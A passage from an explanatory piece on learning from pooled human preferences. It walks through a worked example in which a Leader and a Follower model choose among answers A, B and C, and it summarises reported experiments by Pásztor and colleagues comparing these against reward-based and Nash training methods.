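| A beats B and C at 0.55, B beats C at 0.95 | B | A | A |

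In the running example, the Leader chooses A because A's lowest win rate is 40%, against C, while B's lowest is 20% and C's is 30%. The fitted reward also ranks A first, but the two methods differ in the other rows. With the three groups, the fitted reward favors B even though 65% of people prefer A to B.

The Follower can also keep revising. In the running example, it would answer A with C, C with B, and B with A, so a user would see all three answers within three attempts. Pásztor and colleagues consider this useful when training data pool many people's preferences but each user has their own. In their experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower's answers consistently beat those of models trained with reward-based and Nash methods, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash model. Each of the Follower's answers takes more compute because it requires generating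 both a draft and a revision.
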